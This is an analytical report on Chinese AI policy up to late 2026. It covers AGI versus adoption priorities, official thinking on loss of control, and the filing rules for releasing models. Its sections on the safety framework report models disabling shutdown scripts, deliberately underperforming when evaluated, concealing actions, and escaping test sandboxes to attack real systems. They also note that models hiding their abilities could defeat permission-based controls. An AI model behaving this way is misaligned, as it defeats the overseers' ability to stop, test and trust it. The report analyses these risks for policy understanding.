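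| Shanghai's call on general AI large models | 2025–26 | 500,000 yuan a project | One-year studies |
| Hangzhou's AI funds | Draft target for 2025 | Over 100 billion yuan | Investment in companies |

These sums cannot be added up to give a national total, because they mix grants with investments that funds expect to recover, and the larger figures in the table are plans. The table still suggests that governments plan to put far more into companies than into research on general intelligence.

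### What AI Plus asks for

The State Council's AI Plus opinions of August 2025 set out what the central government wants from AI over the next decade. A month earlier, Singer and Sheehan had called AI Plus a "policy meme", a rallying cry that gave no ministry a specific task. The opinions added dates and numbers. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has translated them.

The State Council aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, when the "intelligent economy" should be an important engine of growth. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and society". The State Council did not specify whether the percentages refer to people, companies or devices. Geopolitechs assumes they refer to people, but officials who have to report success could choose whichever measure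 looks best.

In AI Plus, the State Council does call for some frontier research on foundation models, including deeper basic theory, new model architectures, more efficient training and "multi-path technology exploration". A clause on computing power covers AI chips, very large computing clusters and the national network that links data centres across regions. According to Sinolytics' *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), mismatched power supplies and incompatible technology were already causing difficulties for that network.

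None of the three dates comes with a target for model ability. A ministry could fund BIGAI under the clause on multiple paths, but it could meet every numerical target in AI Plus without doing so. Officials judged on these targets have good reason to put agents into hospitals and factories, and much less reason to fund a ten-year project on machine reasoning.

### The case that AGI is a central aim

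In the Jamestown article, Johnson (2025) calls AGI "a top-priority project" for the Party's technology planners. BIGAI is the best evidence for this view, because it has national backers and AGI is its whole purpose. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software also opened an AGI software centre in 2024. Hannas and colleagues go further and say that the national government is racing the United States to build AGI. Since then, the five-year plan of March 2026 has included a promise of "extraordinary measures" to help make China a world leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The promise shows that the leadership cares about the frontier, although a country could lead the world in AI without aiming for AGI.

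Johnson's argument is difficult to test because it treats frontier research and adoption as "mutually reinforcing". Money for either one then counts as money for AGI, so no budget could prove the argument wrong. A fairer test is what the state does when frontier research and adoption compete for the same chips or money. If AGI were the priority, one would expect the state to make sure that the best laboratories had enough chips and money.

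The 2026 funding evidence goes against Johnson. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, in *Китай изостава в надпреварата за изкуствен интелект*, reports estimates from the research firm Rhodium Group that China's big technology companies will invest about $139 billion in AI infrastructure this year, while revenue from their own models covers less than 8% of it. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, against about $280 billion in the United States. Chinese developers are finding it harder to pay for training new models, and DeepSeek is preparing to raise money on the Shanghai stock exchange. The government cannot easily produce advanced chips, but it could provide money. It may be doing so through channels outsiders cannot see, and state investors may yet step in. So far, though, China's leading AGI laboratories do not appear to have first claim on the national budget.

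### The case that adoption comes first

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute argues the opposite in *China's AI Strategy* (2025). He cites the April 2025 Politburo study session, whose main message was to keep AI "application-oriented". He also cites the NPC's 2024 annual session, where most delegates who spoke about AGI thought it a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" a year earlier. His view is consistent with Sinolytics' judgement in July 2025 that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, and with Johanna Costigan's observation that the 2026 Government Work Report leaves out AGI.

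Rinehart's evidence is selective. His extracts from the April 2025 session omit Xi's call for advances in basic theory. NPC delegates have little say over research policy, and their 2024 session took place before DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could come close to the frontier. AI Plus, which came three months after his article, is much better evidence for his view because its numerical targets are all about adoption.

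If the Chinese state reserved computing power for a project to train a model with no planned product, or set an official target for model capabilities, that would be evidence against the view that its priority is AI adoption. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) is already evidence against the stronger view that Chinese officials have no interest in AGI.

Slow adoption would not refute this claim, because governments often fail at their priorities. Outside observers disagree about how well the campaign is going. In *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, Shen (June 2026) reported that experts thought China was ahead in everyday uses. An article in *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika summarised in November, argues that the United States is well ahead. Small Chinese hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek's models found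 they had no systems for collecting the necessary data, and many institutions ran the models on machines they never connected to their other software. Baidu claims that 81% of Chinese companies already use agents in core work, but it sells AI and so has an interest in reporting high adoption. The *Foreign Affairs* account is more convincing because it explains what went wrong.

### Companies with aims of their own

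Both sides tend to treat China as a single actor with one goal. A third reading separates the state, which backs several routes without committing to any, from private companies that want AGI for their own reasons. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) calls the country's approach "managed pluralism", a phrase that suits this reading well.

DeepSeek's declared aim is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was "a certainty" and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people. Executives have commercial reasons to say such things, but the companies' spending suggests that they mean it. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* (November 2026), Alibaba is selling HK$80 billion of new shares and putting all the proceeds into AI infrastructure, and Wu has called profit margins a secondary goal. ByteDance has borrowed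 $29.6 billion as it raises its capital spending to as much as $70 billion, around a thousand times the 472 million yuan in MOST's 2022 call. Much of the money will pay for running chatbots and agents, so it is not an AGI budget either, but it comes from lenders, shareholders and the companies' own income.

Chinese models are close to the frontier but still behind it. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, wrote in late 2026 that they remain months behind American ones on general measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Shen also says they trail closely. Liang Rubo of ByteDance has conceded that his company's model lags the leading foreign ones. Chinese models are heavily used, however. In the week to 12 October 2026, DeepSeek alone handled 35.1% of the traffic among the top 20 models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers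 access to many models. Low prices explain some of that use, and customers still spend more on American models.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian warns that outsiders often mistake ambitions in Beijing's policy documents for capabilities. The same mistake can make a company's achievement look like the result of a state plan. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, and Singer and Sheehan write that its success seemed to surprise China's leaders.

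The state tightened its hold on DeepSeek afterwards. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that officials in Zhejiang province screened investors before they could meet the company's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures protect an asset and keep secrets at home, as a government might do with a maker of jet engines, but they do not determine what DeepSeek builds.

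This third reading would be less plausible if officials began to assign research goals to companies or decide which laboratories got scarce chips, or if companies were found to have given up on AGI because the Party preferred factory software. The public record up to November 2026 contains no clear case of either, though a private instruction to a company would leave few traces. For now, this reading fits the evidence best because it explains why BIGAI exists, why AI Plus has no target for AGI, and why the expensive work on frontier models happens in private companies.

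### Do scarce chips explain the emphasis on adoption?

China might be promoting adoption because it cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier. If so, the policy would change as soon as the chips arrived. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives both Beijing's policy focus and constraints on the industry as reasons why Chinese developers compete in other areas.

Chinese companies have roughly an eighth of the computing power of their American rivals, according to Dir.bg. Qian says the shortage of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint and leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try out new ideas. Singer and Sheehan reported in July 2025 that a lack of high-end chips might delay DeepSeek's next model.

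China is also short of money for AI, though how far it trails the United States depends on which spending is counted. A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, put total AI spending in China in 2026 at about $220 billion, roughly a quarter of the American figure of $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). Capital spending by China's big technology companies is about an eighth of that by their American counterparts. Dir.bg's article concludes that money may be a bigger obstacle than chips. Restrictions on Nvidia's chips add to the money problem by making training more expensive.

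But official interest in adoption is older than the shortage of computing power. The State Council launched Internet Plus, the model for AI Plus, in 2015, and AI was its eleventh item. The American controls on advanced chips date from October 2022. When computing power ran short in 2023, Beijing's city government tried to pool what it had so that large-model teams could keep training models. BIGAI's work on agents that learn from little data also began two years before the controls, so it was not a response to them.

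Adoption uses chips too. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao processed 63 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day at the end of 2025 and 180 trillion a day by June 2026. Every chip used to answer users' questions is unavailable for training, although older chips are more useful for running a finished model than for building a new one. A government that wanted AGI above all and had few chips might therefore hold adoption back. China's leaders are promoting adoption, which suggests they want it for its own sake and that the shortage has mostly strengthened a preference they already had. The case for this interpretation would be much stronger if advanced chips became plentiful and the next targets were still about the use of agents and devices.

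## How do Chinese officials and researchers see the risk of losing control of AI?

Chinese officials now describe loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as both a present and a distant risk. They think standards and supervision can contain it while development continues. Their warnings became more specific and serious between 2024 and late 2026, but the government and its best-known advisers have not accepted that developers should slow down.

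### Three versions of one framework

The main official text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance and has revised it every September since. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard, says version 1.0 was the first time China explicitly addressed a future loss of control. Version 1.0 says it cannot be ruled out that an AI could obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and that such a system might compete with humans for control.

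Version 2.0, published in September 2025, adds that this scenario might begin with a sudden "leap" in AI's intelligence, larger than anyone had expected. The addition matters because regulators can watch for warning signs if abilities grow gradually, but may have no time to react to a leap. Version 2.0 also adds a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

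The classification of risks changed too. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a reprinted television interview, Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law says that version 1.0 concentrated on inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and application risks, which come from how people use it. Version 2.0 gave more attention to secondary risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics, and introduced basic principles for trustworthy AI. Wen says version 3.0, released in September 2026, concentrates on agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

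The framework's basic method has stayed the same. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), it classifies the risks, matches them with technical countermeasures and adds broader governance measures.

| | Version 1.0, September 2024 | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus of the classification | Inherent and application risks | More on secondary risks | Agents and robots as separate items |
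| How people might lose control | A future AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | A sudden leap in intelligence comes first | Models already resist shutdown and deceive testers; AI may speed up its own progress |
| Measures | Technical countermeasures and governance measures | The same, with a principle on preventing loss of control | The same, with detailed controls on agents |
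| Legally binding? | No | No | No |

### What changed in version 3.0

The foreword to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. According to the foreword, AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress in this way. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

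The committee still lists escape from human control among the secondary risks, alongside AI's effects on society, culture and the environment. But it also places several related behaviours among the inherent risks of today's models. To finish a task, a model may break rules, acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. The drafters had imagined a future machine with self-awareness in 2024, but by 2026 they were also describing defects that don't require consciousness and that a developer could look for in a product already on sale.

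In a box in the text, TC260 cites examples from industry reports. Some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others tried to raise their test scores by exploiting weaknesses in the test environment, and ended up breaking into real systems outside it. The committee concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to operate, interrupt and evaluate reliably.

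TC260 names no companies, but the last example matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The box is second-hand evidence and gives no methods or failure rates. It shows which behaviours Chinese officials take seriously, but not how often Chinese models engage in them. At least one has done so, according to researchers who told Reuters that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute in August 2026. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

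The framework's most detailed countermeasures are in an appendix on agents. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column in OhmyNews, compares the appendix to a personnel system. An operator first gives each agent its own identity, then grants it only the permissions it needs. A person has to approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and stops any processes still running. TC260 also sorts risks into five levels in the framework, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread.

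These controls suit an agent that makes mistakes or has too much access. They would probably work less well on a model that conceals its abilities, because operators rely partly on tests to decide which permissions are safe, and such a model can distort the results. The drafters warn that evaluations may be unreliable, but limiting permissions does not solve that problem.

Open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify, pose another difficulty. Chinese developers have promoted them heavily, but TC260 acknowledges that users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot repair every copy. Officials who want AI to remain under human control at all times are therefore supporting an industry whose products cannot be recalled. Developers respond that open models also help defenders, who can inspect and adapt them. Hugging Face's analysis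 of the July intrusion supports this argument, since it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, after more tightly restricted American models proved less useful.

No company has to follow the framework. Wen calls it a measuring stick that regulators can use to judge a company's conduct, and thinks companies that follow it will earn their customers' trust. A regulator could presumably criticise a company for falling short, but it would need another rule to impose a penalty. The framework makes innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务) in the same paragraph that calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risks from AI.

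### Warnings from leaders and regulators

More senior officials took up the subject in 2026. In May the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on agents that named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The Standard reports that developers are to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents, and to recover from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say. Work has also begun on a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says it would be the world's first such standard.

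At the World Economic Forum's summer meeting in Dalian in June, Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology and ethical lapses", according to *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, an AFP report in The Standard. He added that the consequences could be serious if governance failed to keep pace. He was speaking largely to foreign executives and politicians, and was also trying to persuade them that China was a "safe haven" for business, so the speech is limited evidence of what he tells his own ministries.

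Xi's speech in Shanghai in July had more effect on official documents. One of its four main points was strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI safe and controllable (强化风险意识，确保安全可控), and TC260 adopted those words as guidance for version 3.0. A related phrase about building systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response also spread quickly. It appeared in a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, a week after the speech, and TC260 used it in September in its principle on preventing loss of control. In October the Party and the State Council called for such systems in guidelines on high-tech industry, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*.

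Chinese officials now repeat a leader's phrase about loss of control, which shows that the subject has become safe for them to raise. A ministry engineer who wants money to monitor AI agents, for example, can now quote the cabinet. But officials can repeat a phrase without thinking hard about it, and the October guidelines are mostly about growth, AI Plus and wasteful investment.

Some officials have gone beyond the standard phrases. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes, get round safety limits and attack real systems outside them. Her description resembles the Hugging Face intrusion, which had happened less than two months earlier.

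### Chen Yixin's call for a risk control system

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage. In a September 2026 article for a CAC magazine, he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks to be set up soon. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarises his argument.

Chen began with political risks, writing that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict cheaply, which threatens China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He then discussed cyberattacks, foreign intelligence agencies that collect data with AI, and Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also complained that other countries restrict access to technology in the name of national security, and observed that algorithms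 increasingly decide how accurate military strikes are. According to Reuters, he also named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to China's critical infrastructure.

He proposed closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. He also wanted more research on chips, basic software and where AI is heading, and faster work on AI-specific laws covering research, development, use and oversight.

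In China Daily's account, almost every danger comes from a person or a foreign state using AI against China, and there is no mention of a model escaping its developers. The article is clearly about 安全 in the sense of state security and should not be counted as a warning about runaway AI. This focus is to be expected from a minister whose job is catching spies, so it is weak evidence of other agencies' priorities. His platform could still help against loss of control, because people who monitor networks for foreign attacks might also notice an AI agent attacking them on its own.

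### A disagreement in the Party press

Party publications offered quite different views of AI within six months. In June 2026 Yang Jianlei published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* in *Hongqi Wengao*, a theoretical periodical on *Qiushi*'s website. He gave a Marxist account of AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness, values or moral responsibility, and rejected the idea that it was "digital life" or an all-powerful black box. He described the panic about machines replacing people as a fog that could lead to serious strategic misjudgements. His argument addresses the fear of a conscious rival better than the behaviour in TC260's box, since a tool without a will can still disable a shutdown script.

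The tone changed after the Hugging Face incident. On 24 July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary by Zhong Yan on the same website, compared the agents to a pupil who breaks out of an exam room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong wrote that the models bore no malice and were removing obstacles to finishing a task. Zhong used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of a machine that turns the Earth into paper clips to explain how a harmless goal could lead to disaster, and added that an AI could also combine hundreds of individually safe steps into a course of action its designers had never imagined.

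Zhong then set out both sides of the scientific argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the probability of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong sided with those who see a "real" risk, but insisted that refusing to develop or use AI was never the answer. The commentary also used the incident politically, as proof that America's market-led approach lets AI get out of control.

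*Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, published a stronger warning in mid-November. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports that the journal described an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others took it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, though even this reading means that its editors considered human extinction a respectable topic. The warning did not call for a slowdown.

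Researchers who study long-term risk have also appeared in the official press. In January 2026, ten months before *Qiushi*'s warning, the website of the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily Online, published a dialogue with Zeng Yi on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. Zeng is a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing.

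Company leaders seem less worried. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they may see self-improvement mainly as a way to cut the cost of research, while TC260's drafters see it as a possible cause of losing control.

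### Replies to the calls for a slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to pace frontier development deliberately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. Amodei also described Chinese AI as a threat to American national security, which made a friendly response from the Chinese government unlikely.

Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied on 14 September that "threat narratives", confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. He was more conciliatory the next day, when he called for prompt safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 of the framework, published the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*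 (2026), a Press Trust of India report. He said that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the United Nations should play the main role.

Guo thus accepted the danger but did not take up the proposed remedy, as outside experts had expected. Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that these experts did not think the two presidents would agree to a slowdown at their September summit.

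Chinese researchers gave a fuller answer on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by Tsinghua University and two universities from Hong Kong and Singapore. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays. Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies deploy new capabilities. Altman said OpenAI had also slowed down, and that this had significantly hurt its competitive position.

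Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* retells a *South China Morning Post* report of 3 December on the researchers' response. In it, Gao Wen says that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gao gave the first Politburo lecture on AI in 2018. He now directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy.

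Gao's exception covers much of what people mean by loss of control, so he was not dismissing the danger. He disagrees with Amodei about whether a government can identify the dangerous systems and restrict only those. Xue Lan, who chaired the session, raised the main difficulty with that plan, which is that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when one will cross the limits they have set. If they don't, a restriction aimed only at such systems could come after the damage was done. A general slowdown would avoid this problem, but it would also hold back many harmless models, which is Gao's objection.

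Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with interests of their own. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He recommended civil aviation as a model because its strict safety rules have not stopped innovation, and he also called for mandatory incident reporting.

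Gong's comparison with aviation supports a more cautious conclusion than the one he drew. Aviation authorities certify a new aircraft before it carries passengers, and they ground a whole type when they suspect a dangerous fault. Applied to AI, this would resemble Amodei's waiting period. Market forces are also a doubtful guide, since Altman complained that competition punishes a company for slowing down. Gong's demand for incident reports is easier to defend, because setting the pace by evidence requires collecting it. He wants China and the United States to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident for the notification channel they announced in September.

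Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, treats the Hong Kong remarks as a sharper form of the Foreign Ministry's reply, which he says dismissed the September proposals as fearmongering to preserve American supremacy. Guo's words in Global Times were milder than this description. Free Press Journal's headline calls Gao and Gong "leaders", but they are advisers. The official news agency's dispatch, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), covers the speeches by university heads and Hong Kong's justice secretary but omits Gao, Gong and the argument about slowing down. Gao and Gong's position is close to the government's published one, but it would be wrong to quote them as government spokesmen.

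### Is the concern real, or mainly about political stability?

One view, based partly on the state's past actions, is that concern about losing control of AI reflects the Party's older worry about political stability and technology it does not command. Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves in cycles, with the leadership relaxing control when it feels technologically weak and reasserting ideological control when it feels strong. During the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi. The CAC's rule on recommendation algorithms, from the same period, included a vague duty to "actively transmit positive energy".

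Version 3.0 gives this view some support. OhmyNews points out that the list of risks includes "cognitive warfare" and illegal information that threatens ideological security. The drafters even count foreign export controls, which could cut off supplies of chips and software, among AI's inherent safety risks. The column concludes that Americans worry about technology escaping human control, while China worries about it escaping the order of state and society.

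That contrast is too simple. A model deliberately performing badly on a test has no obvious connection with dissent, and writing about it would not help censors. The timing also doesn't fit a purely tactical explanation, because TC260 wrote about self-replicating AI in 2024, two years before Amodei's appeal gave Beijing a diplomatic reason to look responsible. Tse, who works with researchers in both countries, says that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and rank them.

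The two motives can also support each other. A party that seeks control over all of society has its own reason to fear AI that people can't control, and an AI agent that breaks into a power company's network threatens public order no matter who sent it. This would explain why officials pay the most attention to agents and cyberattacks, where loss of control and state security overlap.

It is less clear how much the government would give up to reduce the risk. According to OhmyNews, 26 research institutes, universities and companies worked on Version 3.0. That is a real effort, but describing a danger takes much less work than testing every new model for it. The planned mandatory standard for agents would be better evidence of the government's willingness, because companies would have to spend money on meeting it and could fail.

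In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. The Standard cites this as proof that China can delay a technology when officials think governance has fallen behind. It does prove that the state has this power, but the CAC's main worry then was the content chatbots would produce. Officials could have used the same power to address loss of control after Kimi K3 escaped from a British sandbox. Reuters mentioned no penalty or suspension, although it was writing only a month later.

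The concern therefore looks real, though political motives also shape it. It has produced warnings, guidance and a draft standard, all compatible with rapid development. If a regulator stopped a Chinese company from releasing a commercially important model because the model had deceived its testers, that would show that the concern can also limit development.

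## Which rules apply to a powerful model today?

A Chinese developer doesn't need the CAC's permission to train a powerful model, although an ethics committee may have to review the project. Most of the binding AI rules in force in early December 2026 apply when the developer offers the model to the public in China. They deal mainly with training data and the text the model generates.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, is a good example because of its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Global Times (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model. The table shows the steps for releasing such a model to the Chinese public.

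| Step | Who decides | What they check | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | Whether the data has lawful sources | Penalties under data and copyright law |
| Algorithm filing | The CAC | A description of the algorithm and the developer's own assessment of it | Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Filing of the generative AI service | The local cyberspace office, then the CAC | Training data, sample answers and refusals | Suspension of the service |
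| Labelling | The developer and the platforms that carry its output | Visible and hidden labels | Penalties under other laws |

### From training to launch

Article 7 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services requires a developer such as Moonshot to use training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for using personal information. The developer must also take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. In practice, the CAC looks at the data when the developer applies to launch, after it has built and paid for the model.

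The rule on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires the developer to file its algorithm with the CAC before launch or within ten working days of it. Despite its name, the rule also covers algorithms that generate content, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The 2022 rule on synthetic media also requires companies that supply the technology to other services to file. Moonshot could therefore have to file both for its own chatbot and as a supplier. The maximum fine for not filing is about $14,000, which is very little for a company of Moonshot's size.

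The generative AI measures also require a security assessment, and the CAC runs a separate and much more demanding filing process for the service as a whole. *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026), a legal commentary on Mondaq, says that developers usually have to explain where the model came from, what data they trained it on, what it can do, and how they control its content and risks.

TC260's voluntary standard, the Basic Security Requirements, describes the tests. Under the February 2024 version, people check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Testers then ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of its answers must pass. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The last limit stops a developer from passing by making the model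 refuse everything.

The 31 risks range from undermining the socialist system to discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable medical advice. Under the standard, developers should be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but the standard includes no test for any of these behaviours. A model like Kimi K3, which bypassed a British sandbox, could pass every numerical test in the standard.

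The Chinese word for filing, 备案, normally means putting something on record, but this procedure works more like a licence and takes longer than merely recording a document would. In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

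Like other departmental rules, the measures take most of their penalties from higher laws. Where those laws provide none, Article 21 lets regulators issue a warning or order corrections, and suspend the service if the developer refuses or the case is serious. For a company competing with DeepSeek and Alibaba, a suspension of a few months would cost far more than any fine for not filing.

### After launch

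The developer remains responsible for what its service produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Any app that uses the model must show users the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to a notice from the CAC (国家网信办), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

Separate labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. They require the developer to add a visible or audible label to AI-generated text, images, sound and video that might mislead people, and to put a hidden label identifying the company in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects signs of AI, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. A user can ask the developer for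 output without the visible label, but the developer then has to keep a record for at least six months. Hidden labels can help the police trace a fake video, though someone who wants to deceive people can often remove the metadata.

Since 1 January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has included an article on AI. *Who Governs the Machine* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the amendment as adding "dedicated AI compliance provisions" and a wider reach abroad. The quoted phrase overstates the AI article, which a company could hardly break because it sets aims for the state and does not require Moonshot to pass a test or submit a form.

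The rest of the law matters more to companies. Since the amendment, a network operator whose security failures cause especially serious harm can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). That penalty could apply to an AI developer, but it would depend on the damage to networks, not the model's capability.

### What stays outside the rules

Most of these duties depend on two conditions. The generative AI measures apply to a company that offers a service to the public in mainland China. The assessment and filing duties apply if the service also has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力), roughly the ability to sway opinion or move people to act. A 2018 CAC rule defines this broadly enough to include forums, chat groups and live streaming. A general chatbot with millions of users would be hard to exclude.

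The measures do not cover research that a company does not offer to the public. According to the Mondaq commentary, they also do not, in principle, cover an AI tool that only a company's own employees can use, although the laws on data and personal information still apply. Moonshot could therefore train a model far more powerful than K3 and use thousands of copies for its own research without filing anything under the measures. The self-improving AI that TC260 warned about would probably be running inside a company well before the public could use it.

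The measures also don't cover a service offered only to people abroad. It is less clear how they apply to open models, because they regulate services, and a file of weights (the model's learned parameters) is not obviously a service. The measures apply more clearly to whoever runs the model. A company that runs an unfiled open model on its own servers and offers it to the Chinese public normally has to file as if it had built the model itself.

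If the model's developer has already filed it, a company that connects its app directly to the model only has to register with the local cyberspace office. Many companies assume they don't need to register. The Mondaq commentary describes one that launched an app on a filed model, believed the developer's filing was enough, and had to correct this after a local inspection. Writing prompts or connecting the model to a company's documents normally leaves the app in the registration category. Substantial retraining may require a full filing, but no public rule specifies how much retraining would trigger that requirement.

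The same rules apply whether the model runs in a data centre or on a phone. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) reports September filings for phone-based services from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun.

### How strictly the CAC enforces them

In April 2026 the CAC started a national campaign against abuses in AI applications and made missing filings and registrations a priority of its first phase. According to the Mondaq commentary, regulators in that phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal content, acted against 26,000 accounts and took 1,300 AI products off sale. The commentary does not specify how many of the 14,000 lacked a filing, or how many had to close rather than just correct something.

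The registers suggest companies took notice. The table combines figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), the Mondaq commentary, 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the CAC's November notice.

| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
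| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In the first four months of 2026, about 30 services a month completed filing and about 24 apps a month registered. Over the next six months, the averages rose to 63 services and 71 apps. Some of the increase must reflect new products, but the most likely reason is the regulators' campaign to find companies that had skipped registration, since registrations tripled just after it began.

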